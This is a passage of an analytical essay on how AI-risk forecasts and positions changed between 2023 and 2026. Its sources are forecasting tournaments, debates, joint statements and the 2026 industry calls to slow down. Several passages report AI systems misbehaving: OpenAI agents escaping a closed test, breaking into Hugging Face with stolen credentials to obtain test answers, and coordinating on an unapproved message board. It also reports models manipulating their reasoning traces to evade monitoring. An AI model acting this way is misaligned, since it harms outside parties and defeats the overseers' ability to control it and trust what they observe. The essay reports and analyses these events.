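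| AI causes two large disasters, the second worse than the first | 5% | 17% | 0.25% | 1.3% |
| AI changes the result of an election on its own initiative | 2% | 20% | 0.3% | 1% |
| AI solves one of several famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% |

Some of these answers are rough. The concerned group gave 17% for the two disasters after about an hour's thought, but had said 37% when given ten minutes to answer a nearly identical question.

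An event that would change someone's mind completely is of little use if it almost certainly won't happen, so Rosenberg and colleagues measured how much each person could expect to learn. If someone's estimate is p, an event has probability c, and the estimate would become a if it happened and b if it didn't, the expected information is

c × D(a, p) + (1 − c) × D(b, p), where D(a, p) = a log(a/p) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − p)).

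Dividing this by the information the person would gain from learning for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe gives the share of their uncertainty that finding out whether the event happens should remove. In one example, someone who puts the risk at 20% sees a 35% chance of an alarming discovery about AI. Their estimate would rise to 28% if the discovery were made and fall to 15.7% if it weren't, so finding out should remove about 2% of their uncertainty. The most informative events for the concerned group scored about 2%, and the most informative event for the sceptics scored about 1%.

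For each group, the most informative event was a change of mind among people like themselves. Sceptics would learn most if superforecasters raised their estimates, but the median sceptic would learn nothing if alignment researchers halved theirs. The effect of a proposal to unite the two sides on committed people may therefore depend as much on who endorses it as on its argument.

The rules of probability also limit how much sceptics can expect to change their minds. A consistent person's estimate today must equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can therefore see at most a 1 in 200 chance of reaching 20%, while someone who puts it at 25% could think it 75% likely that evidence will eventually bring them close to zero. A sceptic who fully expects the next debate to persuade them should already have a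 higher estimate, however open-minded they are.

The two sides would narrow their disagreement most by learning whether METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, or a similar group discovers by the end of 2030 that AI can copy itself, gather resources and evade shutdown. One typical pair, a sceptic who put the risk at 0.2% and a concerned participant who put it at 22.9%, started 22.7 percentage points apart. The discovery would widen their gap to about 30 points, because the concerned participant would become even more worried. Without it, the gap would shrink to about 19 points. On average, the two could expect the gap to close by only about one point. The discovery would, however, raise the median sceptic's estimate tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%.

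Most of these questions stay open until 2030, but one seems to have been answered. The Riemann hypothesis, one of the listed mathematical problems, was proved using AI in November 2026. Both groups had thought this unlikely, the concerned group more so than the sceptics, and neither had expected it to change their estimates much. The median sceptic's estimate would be 0.12% with such a proof and 0.10% without one, and the concerned group's would be slightly lower with it. By their own estimates, then, one of the most striking advances in AI since 2023 gives the two groups almost no reason to agree.

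Another of the events may have happened in part. For it to count, a developer must have tried to disable or destroy an AI system that had cost at least $10 million, after the system sought power in one of several listed ways, such as hacking on its own. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but it is unclear whether OpenAI then tried to disable the model itself. If the event counts, it should raise both groups' estimates, to 30% for the concerned and 0.2% for the sceptics. The break-in also doesn't meet the criteria for the discovery in the table, which requires an evaluator to conclude that AI can copy itself and resist shutdown outside the laboratory. No two major powers have declared war on each other, and no known AI disaster has killed 10,000 people.

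Beyond 2030, the two groups agreed on more than their headline estimates suggest. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important thinking by 2100. The median sceptic put the chance of at least one very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, such as extinction or widespread misery, at 30%, and the median concerned participant put it at 40%. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450.

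### Later forecasts

The 2023 collaboration doesn't seem to have been repeated with the same people, but the Forecasting Research Institute has put related questions to a different panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert surveyed in May and June 2026 saw a 62% chance that a single AI-driven event would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median was 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public.

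Superforecasters were therefore slightly more worried than experts about an event of this size. But 50 deaths is far from extinction, so this does not show that the old disagreement has been resolved. The panel's experts put the chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI advances slowly and 10% if it advances quickly.

Superforecasters also no longer expect slower progress than experts do. In another survey from spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete software tasks that take an expert eight hours, with 80% success, by 2028, while the median expert said 2030. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 of the 2022 questions that had answers by mid-2025 and found the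 two groups about equally accurate overall.

### Debates before an audience

Public debates rarely provide evidence of this quality, because nobody asks the speakers for an estimate before and after the debate. Connor Leahy, co-founder of the AI safety company Conjecture, debated Guillaume Verdon, the founder of e/acc, in a podcast episode called *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer*. They argued about entropy, the value of competition, excessive legislation and how a society can keep power balanced. When Verdon said e/acc was about free energy, not maximising entropy, Leahy asked whether it should then want to collapse the false vacuum, a hypothetical event that would destroy the universe as we know it.

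Taking an opponent's principle to its extreme can expose a bad principle, and it is a fair response to e/acc's founding notes, which rely on physics. But it gives the opponent a reason to restate the principle more carefully rather than abandon it. *On the debate between Jezos and Leahy* says that listeners met a more reasonable version of Beff Jezos, Verdon's online persona. People often choose their words more carefully with an opponent than with their followers, so this is weak evidence that Verdon's views had changed.

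The host of the podcast Doom Debates debated Verdon, Bayeslord and other accelerationists on Twitter in September 2023. The host's position is on record from both before and after the debate, and it did not change. Introducing the recording more than two years later, in *I Debated Beff Jezos and His "e/acc" Army* (2025), the host still considered doom extremely likely and imminent.

In spring 2026, Verdon debated Buterin for more than an hour and a half on a podcast run by Andreessen's firm. In a16z Podcast's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), the moderator, Eddy Lazzarin, asked them about whether anyone can or should steer AI progress, the danger of concentrated power, and what open source would do to spread the benefits. The two had held similar views on power for years, since e/acc's founders had always distrusted central control and Buterin had called d/acc "a subspecies of e/acc"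 in 2023. Agreeing about it in the debate would therefore not show that either had persuaded the other. They had disagreed about steering for just as long. Buterin wants people to choose which technologies come first, whereas e/acc trusts competition among many experiments to decide. Buterin's views had certainly not become closer to Verdon's by November, when he was defending employees who walk out of AI companies.

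*Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, suggests one reason such debates change so little. It sorts claims about AI risk from Lex Fridman's podcast into definitions, facts, causes and moral values, and traces the dispute about existential risk to differing beliefs about causes. If that is right, speakers who attack each other's values are missing the source of their disagreement about the odds of catastrophe. Whether humans must stay in charge is still a question of values, which a better theory of causes would not settle.

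### Writing down what they agree on

Joint writing leaves a clearer record than a debate because the writers have to agree on exact words. In July 2025, a workshop in Washington brought together people who wrote *AI 2027* and people who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay arguing that AI will spread gradually, as electricity did. They spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

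Four months later, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) listed 11 points that both sides accepted. On forecasts, they agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until it reached strong AGI, meaning it could do virtually everything top humans can. They also agreed that things would not be normal at all if that happened within a decade. They expected most existing tests of AI to become too easy soon. They thought AI might still fail in 2029 at simple chores such as booking a flight, and that it would be at least as important as the internet.

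Their policy points included:

- Researchers should keep working on alignment, which nobody has solved, but society should not rely on it as the only defence.
- AI systems should not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons or government decisions.
- Developers should disclose their safety measures, independent auditors should check their systems, and whistleblowers should have more protection.
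- Governments need enough expertise to follow the industry, and should watch for any company whose AI is improving rapidly in secret.

The two sides did not resolve their main disagreement. The *AI 2027* team thought strong AGI more likely than not within ten years, with median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan expected humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects six of Kapoor and Narayanan's claims, including that people could control a far more capable AI without having aligned it and that the speed of AI progress has strict limits. Kapoor and Narayanan said they would be more likely to be wrong if AI succeeded in improving itself, though they expect a lack of real-world experience to hold such systems back.

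The article records a change of estimate that the other side did not cause. When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, its authors' median dates for strong AGI were 2028, 2031 and 2031. By the time of the article, they had moved these dates later, which they attributed to events and to improvements in their own model. This brought them closer to Kapoor and Narayanan for a while, but by November 2026 one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, thought AI was slightly more likely than not to automate AI research completely in 2027.

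Opponents can also be wrong about what they agree on. All five authors expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis makes that forecast hard to rely on, even if people had a part in the proof.

Kokotajlo discussed the same questions with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, an episode published on 27 November 2026. The host said the two agreed on much more than he had expected (Patel, 2026). They differed mainly over the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, which Erdil put at around 20% and Kokotajlo above 50%. They disagree about a feedback loop in which AIs doing research with a fixed supply of chips and data keep finding ways to use them better, which makes the next AI researchers better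 still. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to expect the loop to run very far. His median date for full automation of work is 2040.

The gap between 20% and 50% is much smaller than the one between the groups in 2023, but Erdil was estimating how soon such AI might arrive, while the earlier groups were estimating whether AI would cause a catastrophe. He and Kokotajlo also disagreed about how well future AI would treat people and how reassuring it is that today's models mostly seem nice. Such disagreements can lead people to expect opposite results from superintelligence even when they agree that it is near.

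### Agreement on policy without agreement on risk

Such exchanges have produced more agreement about what to do than about how dangerous AI is. Patel reports that Kokotajlo and Erdil both wanted a plan for how AI might transform the world, and both thought the United States should stop antagonising China if the world is likely to need a treaty. In the 2023 collaboration, one sceptic said that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying would justify the same policies as a 25% chance, because both are "too damn high".

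Not everyone reasons that way, and most of the policies both sides support require little sacrifice from optimists. An optimist can accept audits and disclosure to gain public trust, but a pause would delay the benefits that optimists care about most. Erdil thought it was too early for a pause, while Kokotajlo thought that people would probably lose control of AI unless companies slowed down substantially. By the earlier rough calculation, anyone who puts the total risk of extinction below 0.75% will refuse even a year's delay, however many other policies they share with safety advocates. The gap in risk estimates matters most for policies that require large sacrifices, which are the policies safety advocates most want.

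The 2023 results suggest that agreement on policy could still indirectly narrow the gap on risk. Three concerned participants became less worried because they saw governments responding to AI. If a coalition of people who disagree about the risk won real safeguards, some safety advocates might lower their estimates. Sceptics would probably need different evidence to raise theirs, such as a demonstration of AI behaving dangerously.

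### Testing a message

To test how an argument affects people's views, researchers can ask for those views, present the argument and ask again. The clearest recent example comes from a book talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares argued for about 13 minutes that superintelligence would kill everyone. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who completed the same anonymous survey before and after the event. Respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies could proceed largely unimpeded.

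| How much they had heard about the argument | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |
| Everyone, including one person who had heard nothing | 89 | 33% | 7% | +6 points |

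Newcomers changed their estimates a good deal, much more than people who already knew the argument. This fits the 2023 collaboration, whose participants had mostly heard the arguments before. Only two self-described experts changed their answers, so the fall among experts could easily be chance. A person's estimate before the talk did not predict whether it would change, which suggests that familiarity mattered more than prior belief in this audience.

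The experiment is weak evidence about committed optimists, who had little reason to attend a talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The audience's median estimate was about 50% before Soares began. The median was 5% in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, who answered a similar question that didn't assume unimpeded companies. Agreement that AI risk should be a global priority had little room to rise, and went from 93% to 96%. Some people may have raised their estimates to match what they thought the speaker wanted, and nobody checked whether the change lasted. Soares is also an author of both the book and the study.

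Nobody appears to have published even this kind of test of d/acc or of the abundance and pluralist proposals. Buterin's nine polls come closest, but he asked people only once, so the polls cannot show that his essay changed anyone's answer.

A proper test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could recruit people who have publicly called themselves accelerationists or safety advocates, ask for their estimates of the risk and the policies they support, and randomly assign them to read Buterin's essay, a standard essay on AI risk or something unrelated. Suppose an average shift of 5 points would be interesting and individual changes have a standard deviation of about 15 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that shift, researchers would need about 16 × (15/5)² = 144 people in each group by the usual rule of thumb, or 432 in each camp. Recruiting that many committed accelerationists might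 be the hardest step. If d/acc works as its supporters hope, support for protective technology should rise in both camps among those who read Buterin's essay, even if their estimates of the risk don't change.

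## Who joined, who changed position, and what moved them

Nobody has run an experiment on whether these proposals persuaded anyone, so the evidence has to come from what people said and did in public. That evidence is patchy, since few people announce that they have changed their minds, and someone who joins a movement may have agreed with it for years.

### The people around d/acc

In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin thanked eight people by name for reviewing his draft, along with volunteers from Balvi, the fund that pays for air filtering. The reviewers came from both sides of the dispute. Nate Soares worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Jaan Tallinn had co-founded Skype and the Future of Life Institute, which had called for a six-month pause that March. Sriram Krishnan was a partner at Andreessen's firm, and the economist Eli Dourado wrote about how to speed up growth.

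Reviewing a friend's draft doesn't imply agreement, and the later careers of the best-known reviewers don't suggest that Buterin's essay changed their positions. Soares went on to co-write *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Krishnan joined the Trump White House as an AI adviser in 2025, when the administration wanted few restrictions on the industry. Buterin set up Balvi two years before he wrote the essay, so it wasn't a result of d/acc either. Its volunteers already cared about airborne disease, and he based part of his argument on their work.

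Entrepreneur First, a company that helps people found start-ups, opened a programme for defensive technology in 2024 and credited Buterin's essay. Its co-founder Matt Clifford called defensive acceleration "one of the most important ideas in the world today". Clifford had co-led the first AI Safety Summit, held in Britain in 2023, and in January 2025 he wrote the British government's plan for building and adopting AI faster. He seems to have cared about both AI safety and faster AI development before he had the term d/acc for combining them.

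The programme may have changed what some founders worked on. A founder who builds air sensors instead of software for advertisers makes people safer, whatever the founder thinks about extinction. But the programme extended its deadline for listeners of 80,000 Hours, many of whom were already looking for work on catastrophic risks, and some of them might have started similar companies anyway.

In November 2024 the movement had its own day at Devcon, the Ethereum developers' conference. The programme included computer security, biological defence, decentralised AI and tools for finding out what is true. In *The political economy of d/acc* (2024), Dourado told the audience that economic history has many examples of privately funded public goods, and that the same methods might reduce AI risk without central control. This is a partial answer to Nielsen's worry that nobody profits from safety.

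Buterin, Dourado and the economist Robin Hanson closed the day with a half-hour discussion, which the organisers published as *d/acc closing panel* (2024). Hanson had argued against Yudkowsky for years that a single AI was unlikely to take over suddenly, and Buterin had listed him among the more positive respondents to Andreessen's manifesto. Dourado had reviewed the essay a year earlier. Neither had to change his position to take part, and nobody on the panel shared Soares's view that the world must stop building more powerful AI.

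### Praise from both camps

80,000 Hours said in its summary of the interview with Buterin that accelerationists and "doomers" had both found his essay "basically reasonable". The host, Rob Wiblin, believed the essay might be the only thing that both Andreessen and AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes, an account that warns of human extinction, had ever shared with approval.

Andreessen shared Buterin's 10,000-word essay, but this doesn't show that he accepted its argument. Six weeks earlier he had called slowing AI "a form of murder", while the essay described AI as an exception among technologies and raised the possibility of banning the most advanced research. He can't have kept his earlier view and agreed with the whole essay, but he could have liked its first part, about how much good technology has done.

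Buterin's own explanation is that he took the danger of a totalitarian world government as seriously as the danger of AI killing everyone. That probably helped, as did his reputation. Fortune (2023) introduced the essay as the latest treatise by the man who had created the second most valuable blockchain at 19. Participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration expected to learn most from people like themselves changing their minds, and technology founders could see Buterin as one of their own.

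People between the two camps received the essay most warmly. Nielsen liked that it was "not a totalizing vision", unlike e/acc, though he noted that successful labels tend to attract tribes, and "tribe is often the enemy of good thought". Wiblin, like Buterin, put the risk of a terrible outcome at around 10%. He called this almost the most inconvenient probability to have, because it makes neither hurrying nor stopping obviously right. A proposal to speed up some things and be careful with others is most useful to people with that estimate.

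Committed safety advocates objected to the essay's substance. Barnett and Scher, who work at Soares's institute, doubted that defence could keep up, and others told Buterin that his plan was too slow if the world had only a few years left. "Basically reasonable" fairly describes how both sides heard the essay's tone, but few committed people on either side adopted its programme.

### What happened to the accelerationists

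On the weekend after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, just over a week before Buterin published his essay, Andreessen reposted a thread that began by attacking "Doomer people" for "this ridiculous stunt". Guillaume Verdon, e/acc's founder, replied to the attack, "This was always their plan" (both in Fortune, 2023).

Two and a half years later, in May 2026, Andreessen and Verdon sounded no friendlier. Organisers had advertised a month-long, all-expenses-paid residency for people who wanted to make videos about the dangers of AI. According to Clarke's *Why E/Acc Feels Psychopathic*, Andreessen called the core of the safety movement "a Berkeley lifestyle grift", and Verdon, who had publicly debated Buterin only weeks before, called the residency "evil". Clarke would side with the accelerationists "every time" but thinks they seem unhinged to most people because they are indifferent to the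 harm AI will do along the way.

Andreessen's view of what holds technology back hasn't changed much either. In *Beyond P(doom)* (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026), a conversation from June, he argued that many of the biggest barriers to progress are regulations, policy choices and a shortage of infrastructure.

Far fewer people now call themselves accelerationists, but this is poor evidence of conversion, since people may have dropped the label without changing their views. In 2023 the label had attracted, besides Andreessen, the head of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, Garry Tan, and the former official Jim O'Neill, as The New Atlantis reported. By 2026, according to *The slow death of the accelerationist*, the movement was mostly dead because AI had become ordinary. Believing in AI no longer set anyone apart, and many enthusiasts were worrying about their own jobs and businesses. A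 reader added that e/acc supporters had wanted an unregulated technology industry and largely got it.

Buterin, whose d/acc is the best-known bridging vision, is also the clearest case of someone who changed position because of the exchange around it. He told 80,000 Hours in 2024 that his estimate of the risk had fallen from about 10% to 8 or 9%, because AI had improved less in the previous year than he expected. He also thought that engineers had perhaps become more careful and that the public had begun to take the subject seriously. Yet safety advocates' argument about short timelines led him to support much stronger restraint over the next two years.

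### The slowdown calls of 2026

People who run or work for AI companies moved much more visibly in 2026 than the writers who had been arguing since 2023.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic reveals that its unreleased Claude Mythos model found and exploited old, unnoticed flaws in widely used software |
| 4 June | Anthropic calls for a way to pause AI development worldwide |
| 21 July | OpenAI reveals that its agents broke into Hugging Face and another company |
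| 28 July | Employees of competing companies publish *Pacing the Frontier* |
| 18 August | OpenAI discloses a two-week pause in training |
| 6 September | OpenAI's chief scientist writes that no company can responsibly keep going at full speed for much longer |
| 12 September | Amodei calls on AI companies to slow down |
| 29 September | Companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence |
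| November | Amodei proposes legal limits on AI that improves itself |
| 3 December | The White House sets deadlines under the Accord |

The break-in at Hugging Face began as a test of hacking skill. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that two OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment through a previously unknown flaw, reached the internet, and used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face noticed and contained the attack days before OpenAI connected it to its own test. Nolan reports that the models were trying to get the answers to the test. METR concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly motivated to learn how OpenAI would score them. It found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI thought it had isolated were using an unapproved message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

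Both camps could find support in this incident. The agents attacked another company without being told to, which is the kind of behaviour safety advocates had predicted. But they were pursuing a high score, the aim their makers had given them, and a small company stopped them, so an optimist could reasonably see the incident as a badly secured test.

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for pacing the development of AI that does AI research. By Mowshowitz's count, 1,224 had signed a day later, and more than 1,300 had by early August. The wording explains much of this support. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz praises the drafters for asking only for the ability to slow down later, for choosing "pace" over "pause", and for not stating the full extent of their fears. Peter Wildeford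 of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many signatories, told Nolan, "they don't want a pause". The drafters had found a step that people with different estimates of the risk all wanted to take, much as Buterin hoped to do with protective technology.

In September company leaders went further. Amodei published his call for a slowdown on a Saturday, and by Monday the heads of some of the largest AI companies were supporting it, according to Gibson (2026) in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*. They included Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. All three had already backed public warnings that AI might be catastrophic. Musk signed the letter asking for a pause in March 2023, and Altman and Hassabis signed the statement on extinction that May. In September they became willing to say that the industry should slow down now.

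Amodei's November plan made the request more specific. It would require companies to assess risks, accept outside testers and let evaluators work inside their laboratories, and it would let the government block dangerous training. Its most unusual part is a waiting period that Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calls a "speed limit". A company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic already uses a 14-day version internally.

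With a 90-day wait, a company could take at most four such steps a year, and with a 60-day wait at most six. Anthropic's own 14-day wait would allow 26. If each step takes a year of work, a 90-day wait adds about a quarter to the time. If AI could do the work in a month, the same wait would make each step take four times as long. The rule would therefore slow a company only slightly while progress depends mainly on people, and most if AI speeds up the work, which is the situation safety advocates fear. It is far milder than Buterin's soft pause, and Amodei opposes a general pause.

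The Accord is voluntary. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter, "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for all AI. Reuters reported that the White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, with minimum standards for internal controls to follow by 31 January. These commitments don't require any company to slow development. Kapoor, Narayanan and the *AI 2027* team had agreed on independent auditing, among other points, in 2025.

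### The reasons people gave

Altman's change of position has the clearest dates. In June he and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company's aims included an automated AI researcher, faster economic growth and a personal AGI for everyone. According to TechRadar's *Entirely automating everything is not the future we want*, they expected AI to be doing a significant part of OpenAI's research by March 2028. In July, after the break-in, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported Altman saying that it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause training. He thought AI progress might have to slow to give society time "to harden around some of these new capability levels".

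OpenAI's aims had not changed by September, when Pachocki repeated the same three. His reasons for slowing are more technical than Altman's. OpenAI's reasoning models work through a problem in words before they answer. The company tries to reward only the results, not the written reasoning, so that a model has no direct incentive to hide a bad plan there. Researchers can then read the reasoning to see what the model is doing. Pachocki (2026) reports in *An Alien Mind* that this method is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and OpenAI has to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can solve more problems without writing anything down.

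He also expects AI to speed up its own development, and says he is concerned that nobody is prepared. His account of the break-in is more careful than most. The agents kept one limit from their training, which was not to trick people, but ignored others. A company gains little by admitting that its main method of monitoring its products is failing, so this admission is better evidence of real worry than a general warning.

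Amodei moved in smaller steps. In January, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported, he criticised "doomerism" for language that sounded like religion or science fiction, but added that the world was considerably closer to real danger than in 2023. In February his company, Anthropic, weakened its promise to stop training. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared governments to Tolkien's Treebeard, who is so slow that he takes a day to say hello. Then Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, described his old strategy as a "middle way", in which Anthropic would show that a careful company could succeed and so push its competitors to be careful too. Over a few months he had become convinced that this was no longer enough, and the first reason he gives is how fast AI had been advancing since about the summer. Delay also matters to him personally, because his father died of a disease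 that became curable a few years later.

The signatories of the July letter describe a similar mixture of motives:

- Geoff Penington of OpenAI used to wish that big improvements in training were easier to find, and now rather wishes they were harder.
- Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, didn't know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no plan for it.
- An OpenAI employee who writes as viemccoy assured "my accelerationist followers" that he would fight a permanent pause.

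Of the signatories' own statements, the last of these comes closest to a vision that could unite the two sides. He hopes for "a thousand beautiful futures" in a galaxy that many superintelligences share, which is much like what pluralists want. But he said he signed because recent events had shown that alignment needs more resources than people had thought. Those events persuaded him to support a slowdown, and his vision seems to be what he thinks it should lead to.

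One commentator, whom Mowshowitz calls only Nick, says he used to think that slowing down was pointless, because a year's pause in the days of GPT-2 would have changed nothing. He changed his mind after seeing how much AI agents were speeding up the best alignment researchers. He now thinks that six more months might be decisive, because more safety research gets done each month than before.

### Weighing the explanations

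The bridging visions could have influenced these calls without being credited. Altman's hope that society would harden, and the letter's request for time to "develop security measures", resemble Buterin's case for a soft pause. But buying time for defence is an obvious idea, and neither Altman nor the signatories needed an essay to think of it. Altman, Amodei and Pachocki did not mention d/acc when giving their reasons. Pachocki uses defence to argue the opposite, calling it the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly. Showing that the visions mattered would require finding people who cited them when they changed position, or who changed position soon after reading them and before the alarming events of 2026. Of the people traced here, only Buterin fits that description.

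The break-in explains more of the changes in position, but not all of them. Altman and Mowshowitz both changed position after it. Mowshowitz wrote that before the break-in he would have opposed forcing companies to slow down, and that OpenAI in particular might now need to stop and fix its models. But Anthropic asked for a way to pause nearly seven weeks before anyone outside OpenAI knew of the break-in.

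The researcher Andrew Trask's count of signatures, which Mowshowitz cites, is also evidence against the break-in as the main cause. Trask divided each company's number of signatories by its workforce as listed on LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatories | Employees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

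People at Anthropic signed at about three times the rate of employees at the company where the attack happened. Anthropic has always attracted people who worry about AI, and its chief executive had signed too. Employees' existing beliefs, or their managers' views, seem to have mattered more than how close they were to the incident. Fewer than one in 20 employees had signed altogether, though the share was far higher among prominent employees.

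OpenAI's two-week pause in AI training was the first time it had paused any part of its AI development for safety reasons. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), an internal policy had already committed the company to pausing once a model reached a certain level of danger. That earlier commitment may have contributed to the pause as much as anyone's change of mind.

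Faster AI progress is the explanation that best fits the dates. Anthropic had been worried about it since at least the spring, and it explains why people inside the companies changed position more than people outside, who couldn't see the newest models at work. METR, which studied Anthropic's internal data, estimated in November that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. That supports Amodei's account, but Anthropic did not make public most of the evidence METR found most informative, for fear of helping competitors. The explanation would look weaker if people outside saw that evidence and still didn't change position.

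The commercial explanation comes mainly from David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI. In December, Axios reported that he had called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", a charge he had already made against Anthropic in 2025. He also objects to a proposal to apply safety rules to models above a threshold of 10²⁵ calculations. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that this threshold is about 100 times below the leading models, so the rules would burden smaller developers and favour rich ones.

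The argument is plausible in general, since any fixed cost is a heavier burden for a small company, but the figure is doubtful. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote on 4 December that most of the company's models released in 2026, including some of the most advanced in the world, had needed fewer than 10²⁶ calculations. A threshold high enough to exempt every small developer might therefore miss some of the models it was meant to cover.

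A company that only wanted to hold back competitors would ask for rules that put no burden on it and would not slow down unilaterally. OpenAI's record on this is mixed. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* notes that Pachocki's essay appeared three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and on the same day OpenAI announced that AI agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day its researchers did. But OpenAI had also paused training in the summer.

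Anthropic gives something up by waiting 14 days, though not much. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) also reported that some Anthropic investors wanted Amodei to tone down his warnings, although another found them credible. Commercial interest probably explains why companies asked for limits on everyone, since none wants to fall behind alone, but it explains less well why they asked when they did.

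Politicians responded to the same demonstrations. The Trump administration initially opposed restricting AI companies, but Axios reported that it took on an unprecedented role as gatekeeper for the industry after Anthropic revealed what Mythos could do. By July, according to Nolan, it had forced OpenAI to delay the full release of a model and caused Anthropic to suspend two of its own for several weeks. None of the bridging visions had included that sort of control, and Buterin would probably dislike giving one government so much discretion. It is hard to explain such a sharp change by what the administration's members had read.

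### People who dug in

Sacks did not follow his former colleagues. In September he told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), "I think this is becoming a panic." He did not object to companies slowing down voluntarily. According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, he objected to requiring government approval and wanted to rely on liability for harmful products instead. Buterin would also begin with liability. Constantin notes that strict European product liability rules take effect on 9 December 2026. The two men favor similar policies despite opposite estimates of the danger; Sacks considers the fears overblown.

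Eddy Lazzarin, who moderated the debate between Buterin and Verdon for Andreessen's firm, has recorded another episode titled *The Case Against an AI Pause*, according to the a16z Podcast's episode list. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has disagreed with Amodei all year about China and open-source AI.

Some safety advocates also became less willing to compromise. Jacob Coxon, who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry in September. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), he says that both companies are "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, posted in support. Coxon made roughly the choice that Alexander argues against in his essay on SURA. He left in the same week that Amodei asked for a slowdown, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) reported, so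 the industry's new caution was not enough to keep him.

Soares reviewed the employees' letter clause by clause. He was glad it existed and called it "decent by the standards of 2024", but he wanted its signatories to say that the world might need to stop. He objected most to the phrase "To realize AI's potential", which in his view treats AI as a good thing that needs some extra care. If experts disagreed similarly about whether a bridge would collapse, he wrote, somebody would close it at once. He held the same position when he reviewed Buterin's draft in 2023, and the companies have since moved somewhat closer to it. Daniel Kokotajlo became noticeably more hopeful about how people would handle advanced AI when he saw how many had signed the letter.

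The old disagreement over whether to spread AI or contain it also continued through the summer. Days before the employees' letter, another group had published an open letter defending open-weight models. Willison (2026) noticed that Anthropic had not signed it. Amodei replied that the company had never asked for a ban on such models, but he warned that criminals could use them for cyberattacks and biological attacks, and he wanted a crackdown on competitors who train models on the outputs of stronger ones. Buterin would restrict large models more than small ones, so someone who shares his view would have had good reason to sign both letters.
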